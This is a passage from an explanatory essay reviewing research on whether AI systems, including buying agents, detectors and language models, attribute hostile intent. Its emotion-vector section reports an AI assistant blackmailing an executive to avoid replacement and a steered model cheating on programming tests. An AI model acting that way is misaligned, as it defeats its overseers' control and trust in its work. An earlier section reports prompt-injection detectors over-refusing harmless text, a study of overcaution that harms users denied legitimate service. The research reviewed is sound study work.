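*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this, called NotInject. The paper ranked words by frequency in malicious and in harmless datasets, and picked those that ranked much higher in the malicious ones. Language models then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these trigger words, so any alarm on the test is false.

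*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several current detectors on NotInject. Granite, the worst affected, raised false alarms on 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The rates for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard also rose with the number of trigger words, but stayed below 4%. Two others, including the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms, so over-defence is not inevitable. However, NotInject alone can't identify a good detector, because one that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score.

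The effect can be much larger in models that developers have trained to resist attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting a single trigger word into harmless text raised refusal rates by 40–50%, while comparable ordinary words did not. When the researchers put two harmless tasks one after the other, the models' refusal rate for the second was often above 50% and reached 90% in some cases, even though they handled the same tasks correctly when each was given alone. Injected instructions often come after the legitimate ones, so the models had probably learned to treat whatever comes second as an attack.

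The obvious remedy is to make the data more representative. *CAPTURE* (2025) added harmless examples full of trigger words to the training data and tested on others. Tests need such examples too. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) points out that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text can look strong while blocking realistic harmless messages. But according to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), no published method is known to have eliminated false alarms on harmless security-related text from public sources. It also notes a warning from NotInject's creators that their sentences, built around trigger words, may understate the problem of false alarms on realistic text.

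Selective feedback could make a detector worse after its release. If the developers retrain it on messages it let through, they will find the attacks it missed but not the harmless messages it blocked. The sender of a blocked email may never know it was blocked, and so won't complain.

### Learning from a partner's mistakes

Some agents learn by self-play, which means playing a game repeatedly against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every opponent plays to win. The agent never trains with a cooperative partner, so it might treat a cooperative move as a trap.

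The best-known work on self-play and human partners supports a weaker conclusion. It used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players need allies to win. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent from scratch by self-play and found that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. In 2022 Meta's researchers trained agents by self-play while penalising them for straying too far from human play, and one of these ranked first in a tournament with 62 people. Self-play had evidently taught the earlier agent to expect the wrong things of outsiders, but not necessarily hostility. An agent that has only dealt with its own copies might just as easily expect help that a human player wouldn't give.

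Agents can also learn to avoid cooperation even when every partner would benefit from it. Suppose the café chain's agent and the supplier's agent are both learning when to schedule deliveries. If both switch to a new timetable, each gains 10. An agent that switches alone loses 30, and one that keeps the old timetable gets 2 whatever the other does. Early on, the supplier's agent experiments by picking timetables at random. Switching then gives the café chain's agent an average of (10 − 30)/2, or −10, so it learns to keep the old timetable. Once it stops trying the new one, it can't discover that the supplier's agent has finished experimenting and would now switch too.

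*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem, in which agents that learn separately undervalue the best joint action. Its method makes an agent consider several situations that its action might lead to and learn from the best of them, as if its partner will cooperate. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the difficulty as a moving target, because each agent's best choice keeps changing as the others learn.

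An older solution is leniency, which gives partners the benefit of the doubt early on. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) traces the idea to work from 1994. In the version that *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, an agent always learns from results that are better than it expected. It ignores a result that is worse than expected with probability

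1 − e^(−*KT*)

Here *K* is a constant that sets how lenient the agent is, and *T* is a "temperature" that the agent keeps for each action in each situation. *T* starts high and falls a little every time the agent tries that action. With *K* = 1, the agent ignores about 86% of bad results when *T* is 2, and fewer than 10% by the time *T* has fallen to 0.1.

The temperature falls only with use, so the agent is still mostly lenient toward an action it has tried once or twice. This counteracts the hot stove effect. A buying agent with such a rule would probably overlook a supplier's first failed delivery but take the twentieth seriously.

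Leniency is also risky, because some bad results don't come from a learning partner's mistakes. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested agents in a game where two firemen have to coordinate to put out a fire. An agent that stayed lenient could be misled by an action that earned a high reward only by luck, while one that averaged all its results could go back to undervaluing the best joint action. The agents mostly found the better joint strategies in a layout where they could see each other before the outcome was settled, but had more trouble when each had to make an irreversible decision alone. The café chain's agent is closer to the second case, because it sees a cancellation but not what happened at the supplier's depot.

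### Unreliable or hostile

None of these systems clearly concluded that anyone meant harm, so a sceptic can say that their errors are ordinary distribution shift, in which a system makes mistakes on data unlike its training data. On this view, a detector that wrongly flags a message for containing the word "ignore" is not suspicious of the sender.

This describes the detectors well. A model that refuses a harmless task because it comes second, but accepts the same task alone, is hardly weighing the motives of whoever wrote it. The agent that gives up on the new timetable doesn't represent its partner at all. It learns only that switching has led to losses, and it would learn the same if the weather had caused them.

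The objection applies less well to selective feedback. The supplier in the delivery example was 80% reliable throughout, so nothing changed between when the agent learned and when it made its later decisions. The agent went wrong because its own choices determined what it saw.

Distribution shift can explain why a system made an error, but the error is still a hostile attribution if the system wrongly inferred hostile intent. The same is true of a child who grows up among violent people and then moves to a peaceful school. If he thinks a classmate who accidentally bumped into him did it on purpose, he is making a hostile attribution, even though his skewed experience explains it.

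Unlike the detector, the child has an idea of what the classmate wanted and acts on it. Dodge's story interviews provide evidence that children do this. To describe an AI agent the same way, researchers would have to find an internal estimate of the other party's aims, separate from the agent's estimate of how often things go wrong, and show that the estimate of aims drives the agent's response.

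Researchers could start with an agent that buys coffee for a chain of cafés from two suppliers, each of whom fails to deliver one time in five. One has an old van that breaks down. The other fails only when the cafés are about to run out of coffee, and has been seen meeting a rival chain. An agent that estimates only reliability could learn when each supplier is likely to fail, but would have no reason to expect any other harm. An agent that also estimates the suppliers' aims should expect the second one to harm the chain in ways it has never seen him try, such as passing its prices to the rival. A photograph of the broken van should make this agent less suspicious of the first supplier's motives, without making it expect his next delivery to be on time.

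The researchers would then need to change the estimate directly. If they could find the internal activity that represents harmful intent, they could reduce it without changing the agent's expectations about deliveries, and see whether the agent still cut the supplier off. If it did, its opinion of his motives didn't drive the decision.

Cicero, the Diplomacy agent that Meta announced in 2022, met part of this standard by design. It predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages, and used the predictions to plan its own. Its developers called the planned moves "intents", but the term didn't cover motives. A player may march into a neighbour's territory out of spite, out of fear or because an ally asked him to, and the motive can't be identified from the predicted move alone.

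Language models pose a further difficulty because they are trained on a great deal of text about sabotage and can produce a hostile explanation whenever someone asks for one. A buying agent might drop a supplier because of one failed delivery and only afterwards, when the café manager asked why, write that the supplier had done it on purpose.

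## Whether language models have a working counterpart of anger

According to the emotional account, AI systems don't share the human bias because they lack anger, bodily arousal and a self to defend. A language model certainly has no bodily arousal. It is much harder to say whether it feels anything, and experiments on its behaviour can't settle that. But if anger made the insulted students suspicious, it did so by changing their judgement, and an internal state in a model might change its judgement in a similar way. Such a state would be a functional emotion, which shifts a model's behaviour as the named emotion would in a person, whether or not the model feels it.

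### Looking for anger inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models. They work at Anthropic, so they could record the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text.

They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "angry" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion, which makes about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations, skipping the start of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear. Roughly,

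anger vector = average activations in the anger stories − average activations across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed patterns they found in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in the model's activation space, and they could measure how far its activations moved in that direction as the model read or wrote something new.

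The vectors respond to more than emotional words. The anger vector matched a message from a user whose colleague had taken credit for his work and won a promotion, although the message never mentioned anger. In another message, a user reported taking a painkiller. The vector for "afraid" became more active as the researchers raised the stated dose to a dangerous level without changing the other words.

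Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the vectors with one another. The main difference between them corresponded to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings. Another corresponded to arousal, which here means the intensity of the emotion a word describes, not a bodily state in the model. It correlated at 0.66. The researchers weren't surprised by this arrangement, since a much simpler analysis of emotion words might produce it too. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports a similar arrangement in three smaller open models. These results show that the models have learned how emotions relate to one another, which they could do without having emotions themselves.

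### Turning the anger up

Better evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations and see how its output changes. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's score by 303 points on average. A chess player rated that far below an opponent would win about 15% of the time.

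Anthropic's summary of the study for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes another test, in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In a set of scenarios like this one, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time. The version that Anthropic released rarely does.

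Moderate steering toward anger made blackmail more common. Under strong steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. This looks like rage overriding self-interest, and it is hard to explain as a calm calculation with a lower threshold for acting. But strong steering can also push a model's activations far outside their normal range, so the model may instead have been reasoning badly.

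Reducing nervousness also made blackmail more common, so a model without the emotions that restrain people might act more harshly than one with them. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report the largest effects in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a critique of the study. Adding desperation and suppressing calm raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and doing the reverse lowered it to zero.

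In another test, the model faced programming tasks it could pass only by cheating. Adding desperation made it cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. So a buying agent's polite emails would not rule out something like anger inside it.

These experiments weaken the claim that AI systems lack anger because nobody built it into them. Anthropic thinks the vectors come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so representing the customer's anger helps the model predict the message. When developers later train the model to act as an assistant, it may use the same knowledge to predict how the assistant would react.

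Developers still have some control. Post-training made Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors for "broody" and "gloomy" more active and those for "exasperated" and "enthusiastic" less active. This gives some support to Boudry's comparison with breeding, though the training seems to have made the model gloomier as well as less excitable.

### How long the anger lasts

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting state in the model like the anger a person carries from one conversation to the next. Their vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage, which may not be the assistant's own. If the model writes a story about a furious king, the anger vector represents the king's anger and may go back to representing the assistant when the story ends. In conversations chosen so that the user and the assistant would react differently, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was barely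 correlated with their activity just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11).

Earlier text can still affect how a model processes later text. In one test, a user described plans for an anniversary party after writing that his marriage had been going really well or, in another version, really badly. The party was described in the same words both times, but the later stages of the model's processing still differed while it read about the party. A model can also draw on everything in the current conversation, including its own replies. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's first angry email to its supplier was still in the text it read before writing the next one, that email could have kept the quarrel going, much as brooding does in people.

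This would make a model's anger easier to contain than a human manager's. A café chain could keep the model's anger at one supplier from spreading to the next by starting a new conversation for each supplier and carrying over only the delivery records.

### Attention, speed and motivation

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the vectors deserve to be called emotions, even functional ones. In their view, emotions shape how people interpret a situation and also reorganise how they think and act. A frightened person's attention narrows, she decides faster and her body prepares to run. An angry person wants to confront someone and becomes more sensitive to broken norms.

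They accept that Claude interprets situations in a somewhat similar way. But brain-imaging research has not found that each emotion has its own consistent pattern, so a single, reliable vector for fear looks to them more like a learned concept than an emotion. This objection is weaker than it seems, because averaging 1,200 stories would give one vector for each emotion however much the stories differed. The vector therefore doesn't show that the model represents fear the same way every time.

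Their objection about reorganisation is more serious. They argue that the model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for each piece of text, and that its emotion vectors affect the output just as any other feature of the context would. They see no narrowing of attention, no faster decisions and no lasting change in motivation. But they don't require a body, facial expressions or conscious feeling for emotion. They even think a crowd can have emotions, because a shared threat can focus its attention and speed up its decisions.

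Someone could form a hostile interpretation with only some of these changes:

- **Attention** matters most, since narrowed attention is what makes the angry café manager overlook her supplier's good record. A language model could do something similar, because it calculates how much weight to give each earlier word, and those weights depend on its activations. Running the same sequence of calculations every time doesn't prevent this. But as Goldenberg and Gross point out, the study concentrated on what the model produced and not on how emotion changed its processing.
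- **Speed** isn't necessary. Haiku's accusations against its supplier built up over many days. Quick decisions help to explain why Rocky threw a punch before he had seen who was behind him, but a manager who takes a week to conclude that the supplier cheated her has still reached a hostile conclusion.
- **Motivation** to confront someone isn't necessary either, since Dodge's depressed children saw hostile intent and withdrew. It would matter for retaliation, and for any bias that works by protecting the self.

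The critique therefore supports the emotional account less than it might appear to, because a model could fail to meet Goldenberg and Gross's definition of emotion and still have a state that makes it interpret a cancelled delivery as sabotage.

### Putting a model in a mood

Some older research tested whether emotional text changes how models handle ambiguous evidence. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, gave an anxiety questionnaire to twelve models, all long since replaced, and continued with the six that answered consistently. These six scored higher for anxiety after a passage about something frightening than after one about a neutral fact.

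The researchers then asked questions that the evidence couldn't answer. One describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell, much as the buying agent can't tell from one line why its coffee isn't coming. Frightening passages made the models more likely to pick one of the two people anyway. Neutral passages increased that likelihood by about as much, which suggests that almost any extra text had an effect. Bias was slightly higher after passages that produced higher anxiety scores, so emotional content may have added to the effect.

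In 2025 Ziv Ben-Zion and several of the same researchers studied how to reduce anxiety scores in language models. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) questioned what this kind of prompt does. *Sparks of Rationality* compared telling a model to act as if it had an emotion with steering its activations, mostly in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The instructed model reasoned about the emotion it was told to show, noting, for example, that the user wanted it to show fear and that it should therefore avoid gambling. Even an instruction to be mildly afraid made it refuse every gamble. Steering made the reasoning itself sound emotional and changed the model's choices more gradually, as fear does in people.

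The results with anxious prompts may therefore show only that models can play a role. That would still be a problem for the café chain, because an agent playing an angry customer sends the same emails as an agent that is angry.

Tak and colleagues also ran a test closely related to suspicion. Anger makes people rely more on stereotypes when the evidence is mixed. The researchers gave the model evidence for and against someone having broken a rule, then added a detail about the person's role or social category. Neither instructing the model to be angry nor steering it towards anger reliably changed how much it relied on this detail. The researchers suggest that reasoning step by step may have prevented this effect. If so, a buying agent that has to reason before it acts might be less prone to misjudgements caused by anger than one that answers at once.

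Steering the model towards anger had other effects, only some of which matched those of anger in people. The model gave harsher punishments in legal cases, as angry people do, but it was also more generous to people on welfare, whereas angry people are less generous. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger vector may have mixed personal anger with moral outrage. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise reports that steering emotions in economic games sometimes had humanlike effects and sometimes the opposite, depending on the model and the game.

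Emotional words can also change a model's judgement when they describe someone else's emotion. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to first-person accounts of everyday dilemmas. In the most sensitive of the seven models, positive emotions raised the act's moral acceptability rating by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. The more capable models shifted much less, and people showed no systematic shift. A small model might therefore judge a supplier more harshly because his message sounded irritable, even if the model had nothing like anger of its own.

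### Paying to punish

The preprint *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether emotions that arise from the situation itself lead models to punish. In its version of the dictator game, one player splits 30 points with another, giving away between 10 and 15. An observer has 10 points and can spend up to 9 of them, depending on the round, to wipe out the first player's earnings. The researchers compared 1,017 people with four language models, running each model 1,017 times, each time with a description of a different participant to imitate.

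The models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rose sharply when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high after that, while people punished more as the split became more unfair. People also held back more when punishing was expensive. In every model except GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, reported emotion was more closely related to punishment than it was in people.

To test whether emotion caused the punishment, Wu and colleagues removed the questions about how the models felt, and the models punished less. The researchers take this as causal evidence that models use emotion-like states in their decisions. A simpler explanation is that the question prompts the model to respond with the outrage expected in the face of unfairness. In people, an arithmetic question on the same kind of grid did not have the same effect. That makes it less likely that any interruption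 would have the same effect, but it doesn't show that a model's answer about its feelings describes an internal state.

The observer in the experiment also doesn't have to decide whether the split was an accident, because the first player plainly chose it. The models' readiness to punish could make them harsh towards a supplier they already believed to be dishonest, but it doesn't make them more likely to believe that a supplier is dishonest.

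### A self to defend

People may blame others to protect their self-esteem, and this depends on a more general habit of believing what suits them. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, tested models for one form of this habit, wishful thinking. They gave models the probability of an event, such as drawing a blue ball or a football team winning, and varied how much the model or its character would want it to happen, then asked the model for the probability.

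In the first experiment, only two of the four models showed clear wishful thinking, and only about sport while playing a character. For a football result with a 50% chance, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an average estimate of 66.5% when its character badly wanted that result and 40% when its character dreaded it. None of the four models showed wishful thinking about coloured balls. In a second experiment with more models, some became wishful about the balls too, but only after the researchers told them that their character felt hopeful.

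These models are more than a year old, and wanting a team to win is different from wanting to look competent, but the results give no reason to think that models distort their beliefs in their own favor by default. Yongsatianchot and Marsella point out, though, that models often change their answers to please users. A buying agent with that habit might blame the supplier because the café manager already does, which would protect the manager's self-esteem rather than the agent's.

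In a small example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user complains that Claude's last response was useless and a waste of time. Claude begins its reply by thanking him for being direct and telling him he is right. The model gave way at once, unlike the students, who became angry at the sneering assistant's remarks. Post-training probably explains much of the difference, since developers want an assistant that takes complaints well. An agent whose operator had trained it to defend a firm's reputation might respond differently.

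### From anger to suspicion

None of these studies shows that anger makes a model see more hostile intent. In the blackmail test, the executive really was about to replace Alex, and the model had read this in its emails. Steering changed how the model responded to that threat, much as provocation changed how loud a blast players chose in the study by Puzzo and colleagues. Preferences between activities are even less like a judgement about another person's motives.

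*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) has the same limitation, although it concerns hostility towards strangers. The researchers recorded a model's activations as it responded to members of another group in places such as a café or a park, with instructions either to be hostile or not to be. They built a hostility vector from the difference between the two sets of activations. Adding this vector raised the average hostility rating of the model's responses to new encounters from 1.63 to 4.44. This rating measures how hostile the responses were, so the increase does not show whether the model also attributed worse intentions to the strangers.

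A few results hint at a link with suspicion. Sofroniew and colleagues list the words that each vector makes more or less likely. The "afraid" vector favours words beginning with "paran", presumably "paranoid" and "paranoia", while the "loving" vector makes "supposedly" and "allegedly" less likely. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of their small model when they steered it towards anger and offered it a choice of $20 or $30. The reasoning raised the possibilities that the larger sum was a trap and that the user was trying to find out if the model was a child who couldn't handle money. The model then took the $30. Without steering, its reasoning also included a suspicion that the user was testing it, but no suspicion of a trap or an insult. This is one example at a high steering strength, so it may not be typical.

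The link could also run the other way, with a judgement about harm causing the anger. Anthropic describes a case in which the model was asked to help keep young, poorer users spending money, and the anger vector became active as the model recognised that the request was harmful.

No published experiment seems to have changed a model's anger and then measured how much harmful intent it attributed to an ambiguous act. Researchers have directly steered a model's representation of malicious motives, but that doesn't test the effect of anger. A direct test with the café chain's agent would add the anger vector before the one-line cancellation arrived, then ask how likely sabotage was and, as a separate question, what the agent would do about it. Adding a sadness vector instead would test whether other unpleasant emotions have the same effect.

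Even if the steered agent gave a higher estimate, the researchers would need to check it, because an anger vector makes angry words more likely, and "sabotage" may be one of them. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* proposes a similar explanation for why steering changes how often models refuse requests or flatter users. The researchers could therefore have the agent answer with a number, and then show it the photograph of the broken van. If steering had only made angry words more likely, the agent should lower its estimate as much as an unsteered agent would, but if anger had changed its judgement, it might decide that the photograph was fake.

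## What AI systems do when another's intent is unclear

The most direct way to test whether AI systems see malice in accidents is to show them ambiguous acts and record their explanations. Few researchers seem to have done quite this. In the closest study, models judge a stranger in a story, and a wrong judgment has no consequences for them. Other researchers have had models play games with partners who let them down, or lead a country whose rival has just escalated a crisis, but they mostly recorded the models' actions, not how the models interpreted the other side's intent.

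### A stranger's motives

Wu and Shi took their story about false billing from Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues, who had already tested it on people. In it, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that his colleague Dr Schmitt is behind the fraud. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers then rate twelve statements about his motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three concern duty, three concern helping others, three concern his own advantage, and three concern a wish to harm or humiliate others or make them look bad.

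The human ratings come from 125 people who imagined learning of the events directly and 742 who imagined hearing about them later. Wu and Shi compared them with ratings from ten models: Gemma 4 12B, four current Claude models, and five older models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all ten rated his wish to harm lower than people did. The gap ranged from less than a tenth of a point to more than two points. The models also rated him as less self-interested and more eager to help others than people did.

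Kindness alone doesn't explain this, because when Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on every motive, including the good ones. In the parallel story about an insurance company, 201 people had explained the employee's behaviour in their own words. When the employee kept quiet, Gemma said every time that he was looking after himself, compared with 81% of people. So Gemma readily calls someone selfish but hardly ever spiteful. Raihani and Bell's paranoid players, by contrast, saw more spite than others did but no more greed.

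In the same story, Gemma rarely named a wish to harm the colleagues until the story included a sentence giving the employee a grudge. To test whether an unrelated detail about the past would have the same effect, Wu and Shi also tried a sentence about the employee moving an armchair in his apartment a few months earlier. With that sentence, Gemma named such a wish in only 0 to 7% of its answers.

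Gemma therefore has a low expectation of malice by default but readily infers it when given a reason, perhaps too readily. Only the model was given the sentence about the grudge, so it is unknown whether people would have reacted as strongly.

### Whether the model hides its suspicions

Developers train models to be polite, so Gemma might represent Dr Bauer internally as spiteful but still give him a low hostility rating. A buying agent with the same mismatch could describe a supplier kindly while ending business with him.

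Wu and Shi tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property in a model's internal activations. They wrote four versions of a short text about each of 70 everyday events, such as someone reporting a problem to a landlord or a coach, changing only the sentence that stated the person's motive. They trained one probe for each motive on these texts, then applied the probes to Gemma's activations just before it rated Dr Bauer.

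To compare the probe's reading with the rating, they put both on a common scale. A score of 1 is the average for texts that state the motive outright, and 0 is the average for texts that state an opposing motive. These are the results when Dr Bauer went to the compliance office:

| Motive | Internal reading | Rating given |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Own advantage | −0.11 | −0.15 |
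| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The two figures did not differ significantly for either Dr Bauer's wish to harm or his self-interest. The probe detected no malice beyond what Gemma stated, but Gemma described Dr Bauer as more virtuous than it represented him internally.

The probe could detect malice when the story contained it. When Wu and Shi added that Dr Bauer had wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. The sentence about a grudge raised the reading and the rating by similar amounts. But a probe measures only one direction in the model's activations, so it could miss suspicion that Gemma represents in some other way.

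Wu and Shi also steered Gemma towards malice. They subtracted its average activations for texts about duty from those for texts about wishing harm, and added 88% of the difference to its activations just before it answered. Its average rating for the wish to harm then matched people's. Its rating for self-interest rose almost to the human level, and its rating for helping others, which was already above the human level, rose further.

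Researchers can therefore increase how much malice Gemma sees by changing the model internally, which is consistent with the functional account. This doesn't refute the emotional account, because Wu and Shi didn't check whether the same change also strengthened anything like anger. They also measured only ratings, not actions, so an agent steered this way might judge a supplier more harshly and still rebook the coffee.

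### How far the charity extends

Post-training could make a model charitable, since developers want assistants that think well of people. Wu and Shi tried to test this with the version of Gemma that had not been post-trained, but its ratings barely distinguished between motives, which ruled out a useful comparison. However, its internal readings for a wish to harm were no higher than the finished model's, which doesn't support the idea that post-training made Gemma less suspicious.

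It is also unclear whether the models were wrong. Dr Bauer is fictional, so nobody can check his motives, and the human participants may have been too suspicious. Wu and Shi also gave each model an age, a gender and a student status to match the human participants, and told it to answer as that person would. The low ratings may reflect poor predictions of what other people think, as well as the models' own assessments of Dr Bauer.

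The story also differs from an ambiguous provocation in that Dr Bauer plainly meant to report the fraud, and only the motive is in question. The boy who heard the crash in Dodge's experiment had to decide whether the other child had caused it on purpose.

The boy had also lost his prize, whereas the models were bystanders that had lost nothing, faced no consequences for misjudging Dr Bauer, and had never dealt with him before. In Raihani and Bell's game, paranoia had the same effect on people who were only watching as on those whose money was at stake, but this may not hold for models. A model could assume good intent in a stranger at a hospital and still suspect hostile intent in a supplier that has just cancelled its coffee order.

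### What models say they would do

The Violent Behavior Vignette Questionnaire asks people how they would respond to ten everyday conflicts. Psychologists wrote it after interviewing offenders and other community members in Canada about conflicts they had experienced. In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) gave it to language models that have since been replaced, and told the models to answer as people of various ages and races from different parts of the United States.

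When the models had to choose from ten responses, which ranged from ignoring the other person to hitting him, they always chose the most passive ones. Myers and Gao then looked for a hidden preference by calculating the probability that five of the models assigned to each of three descriptions of a response, one passive, one assertive but non-violent, and one violent. The violent description was the most probable in 13% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in 77% for a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Myers and Gao conclude that the models camouflage violent tendencies.

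A less alarming explanation is that a language model's probability for a sentence partly reflects what usually comes next in the text it learned from, and in stories, insults often lead to fights. A model can therefore assign a high probability to a violent response without being inclined to violence itself. The probabilities also didn't match human behaviour very well. The models generally gave violence a lower probability for 15-year-olds than for people of 25 or 35, although Myers and Gao cite research showing that adolescents are more prone to it. They suggest that the models were being careful in case they were talking to a real teenager.

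Even if the models do have violent tendencies, the questionnaire doesn't measure whether they attribute hostile intent, because Myers and Gao, unlike Dodge in his interviews, asked only what the models would do. A model that ignores a provocation may still interpret it as deliberate, as Dodge's depressed children did. A model may also predict a punch because it expects the character to overreact to an accident.

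### Partners who let the agent down

In a repeated game, a model has something to lose and builds up a history with its partners. Game theorists often add noise, which sometimes reverses the move a player chose. This makes provocations ambiguous, because a partner who seems to have cheated may have meant to cooperate. Noise hurts players who retaliate automatically. If two players both follow tit for tat and one cheats by accident, the other cheats in the next round, the first cheats in the round after that, and they can keep taking turns punishing each other.

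In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) built something similar into a game called the stag hunt. In the main version, five copies of the same model each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 2 points whatever the others do. The stag is worth 4 points to each of its hunters if at least three agents hunt it, and nothing if fewer do. The agents announce their choices in turn, each with a short reason.

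Some of the agents are corrupted, meaning the program secretly reverses their choices. If a corrupted agent chooses the stag, the program announces that the agent is hunting a hare, has the model write a plausible reason for this, and scores the round as if the agent had chosen the hare. The other agents cannot know that it meant to help.

An agent that wants to score as much as possible should hunt the stag if there is at least an even chance that two or more of the other four will join in, because half of 4 is 2. If each of the others joins independently with probability *q*, it should hunt the stag when

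1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ − 4*q*(1 − *q*)³ ≥ ½

This is true when *q* is about 0.39 or more. Cooperating can therefore be the better choice even when an agent expects most of its partners not to cooperate.

The hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds with one corrupted agent out of five, but in only 12% with four. Most of this drop came from the program reversing choices. If the program had carried out the choices the agents made in the games with four corrupted agents, the hunt would have succeeded in 78% of rounds. The agents became only slightly less willing to cooperate, even though their partners often seemed to be abandoning them.

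The uncorrupted agents may have been too forgiving. In groups with four corrupted agents, the remaining one averaged 1.44 points a turn, when it could have earned 2 by always hunting hares. The instructions probably encouraged this, since the stated goal was to help the group coordinate, though the agents were also told to consider whether they trusted the others.

The agents' choices matched a simple rule 83% of the time. The rule used only the share of the others who had announced stag so far in that round. This looks more like estimating reliability than judging anyone's aims, though Liu and colleagues did not measure what the agents believed about one another. A partner who hunts hare also isn't attacking anyone and may just be playing safe.

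### When the betrayal is plain

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used a game with no such ambiguity. Two players talk, and then each chooses to split or steal. If both split, they get 3 points each, and if both steal, they get 1 each. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Four small open models played 15 rounds at a time against a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model.

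The researchers gave the models 20 personas, some of which had been badly treated in the past. One persona, Mariana, had a colleague who took credit for her work. Another, Hugo, had a harsh upbringing and retaliates if betrayed. Both players chose to split in about 74% of rounds. Talk of vengeance was more common in rounds where at least one player stole.

A backstory is a crude substitute for experience, and Hugo's tells the model how to behave, so a model that retaliates as Hugo may only be following instructions. Every theft in this game is deliberate, so the players never have to judge whether one was an accident. The models did differ in how they responded to betrayal. Two of the four split in every round of most sessions. The other two varied more and sometimes played grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first betrayal and never again after it.

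In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reports that he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier found similar differences in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game much like split or steal. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against those who betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly against hostile players as a result.

The size of the stakes also seems to affect cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had models play the prisoner's dilemma with every payoff multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10, and report that the scaling changed how much the models cooperated. This doesn't test what happens when one kind of error is worse than the other, because scaling leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If a false alarm causes a loss of *F* and a miss causes a loss of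 *M*, multiplying both by 10 gives a threshold of 10*F*/(10*F* + 10*M*), which is still *F*/(*F* + *M*), so an agent that only compared expected losses would behave the same way at every scale.

Huynh and colleagues use "behavioural intentions" to mean the strategy that best fits a model's moves, such as tit for tat. They did not ask the models what they thought their opponents intended.

### Accidents in a nuclear crisis

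Payne's main study contains something very close to an ambiguous provocation, with much higher imaginary stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced a move and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the one they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

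Whenever a leader chose a move at or above the level of hinting at nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15% chance that an accident would push the move one to three steps higher. Only that leader knew about the accident. The rival saw a move that could be an accident or an attack and often went further than the leader had announced. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

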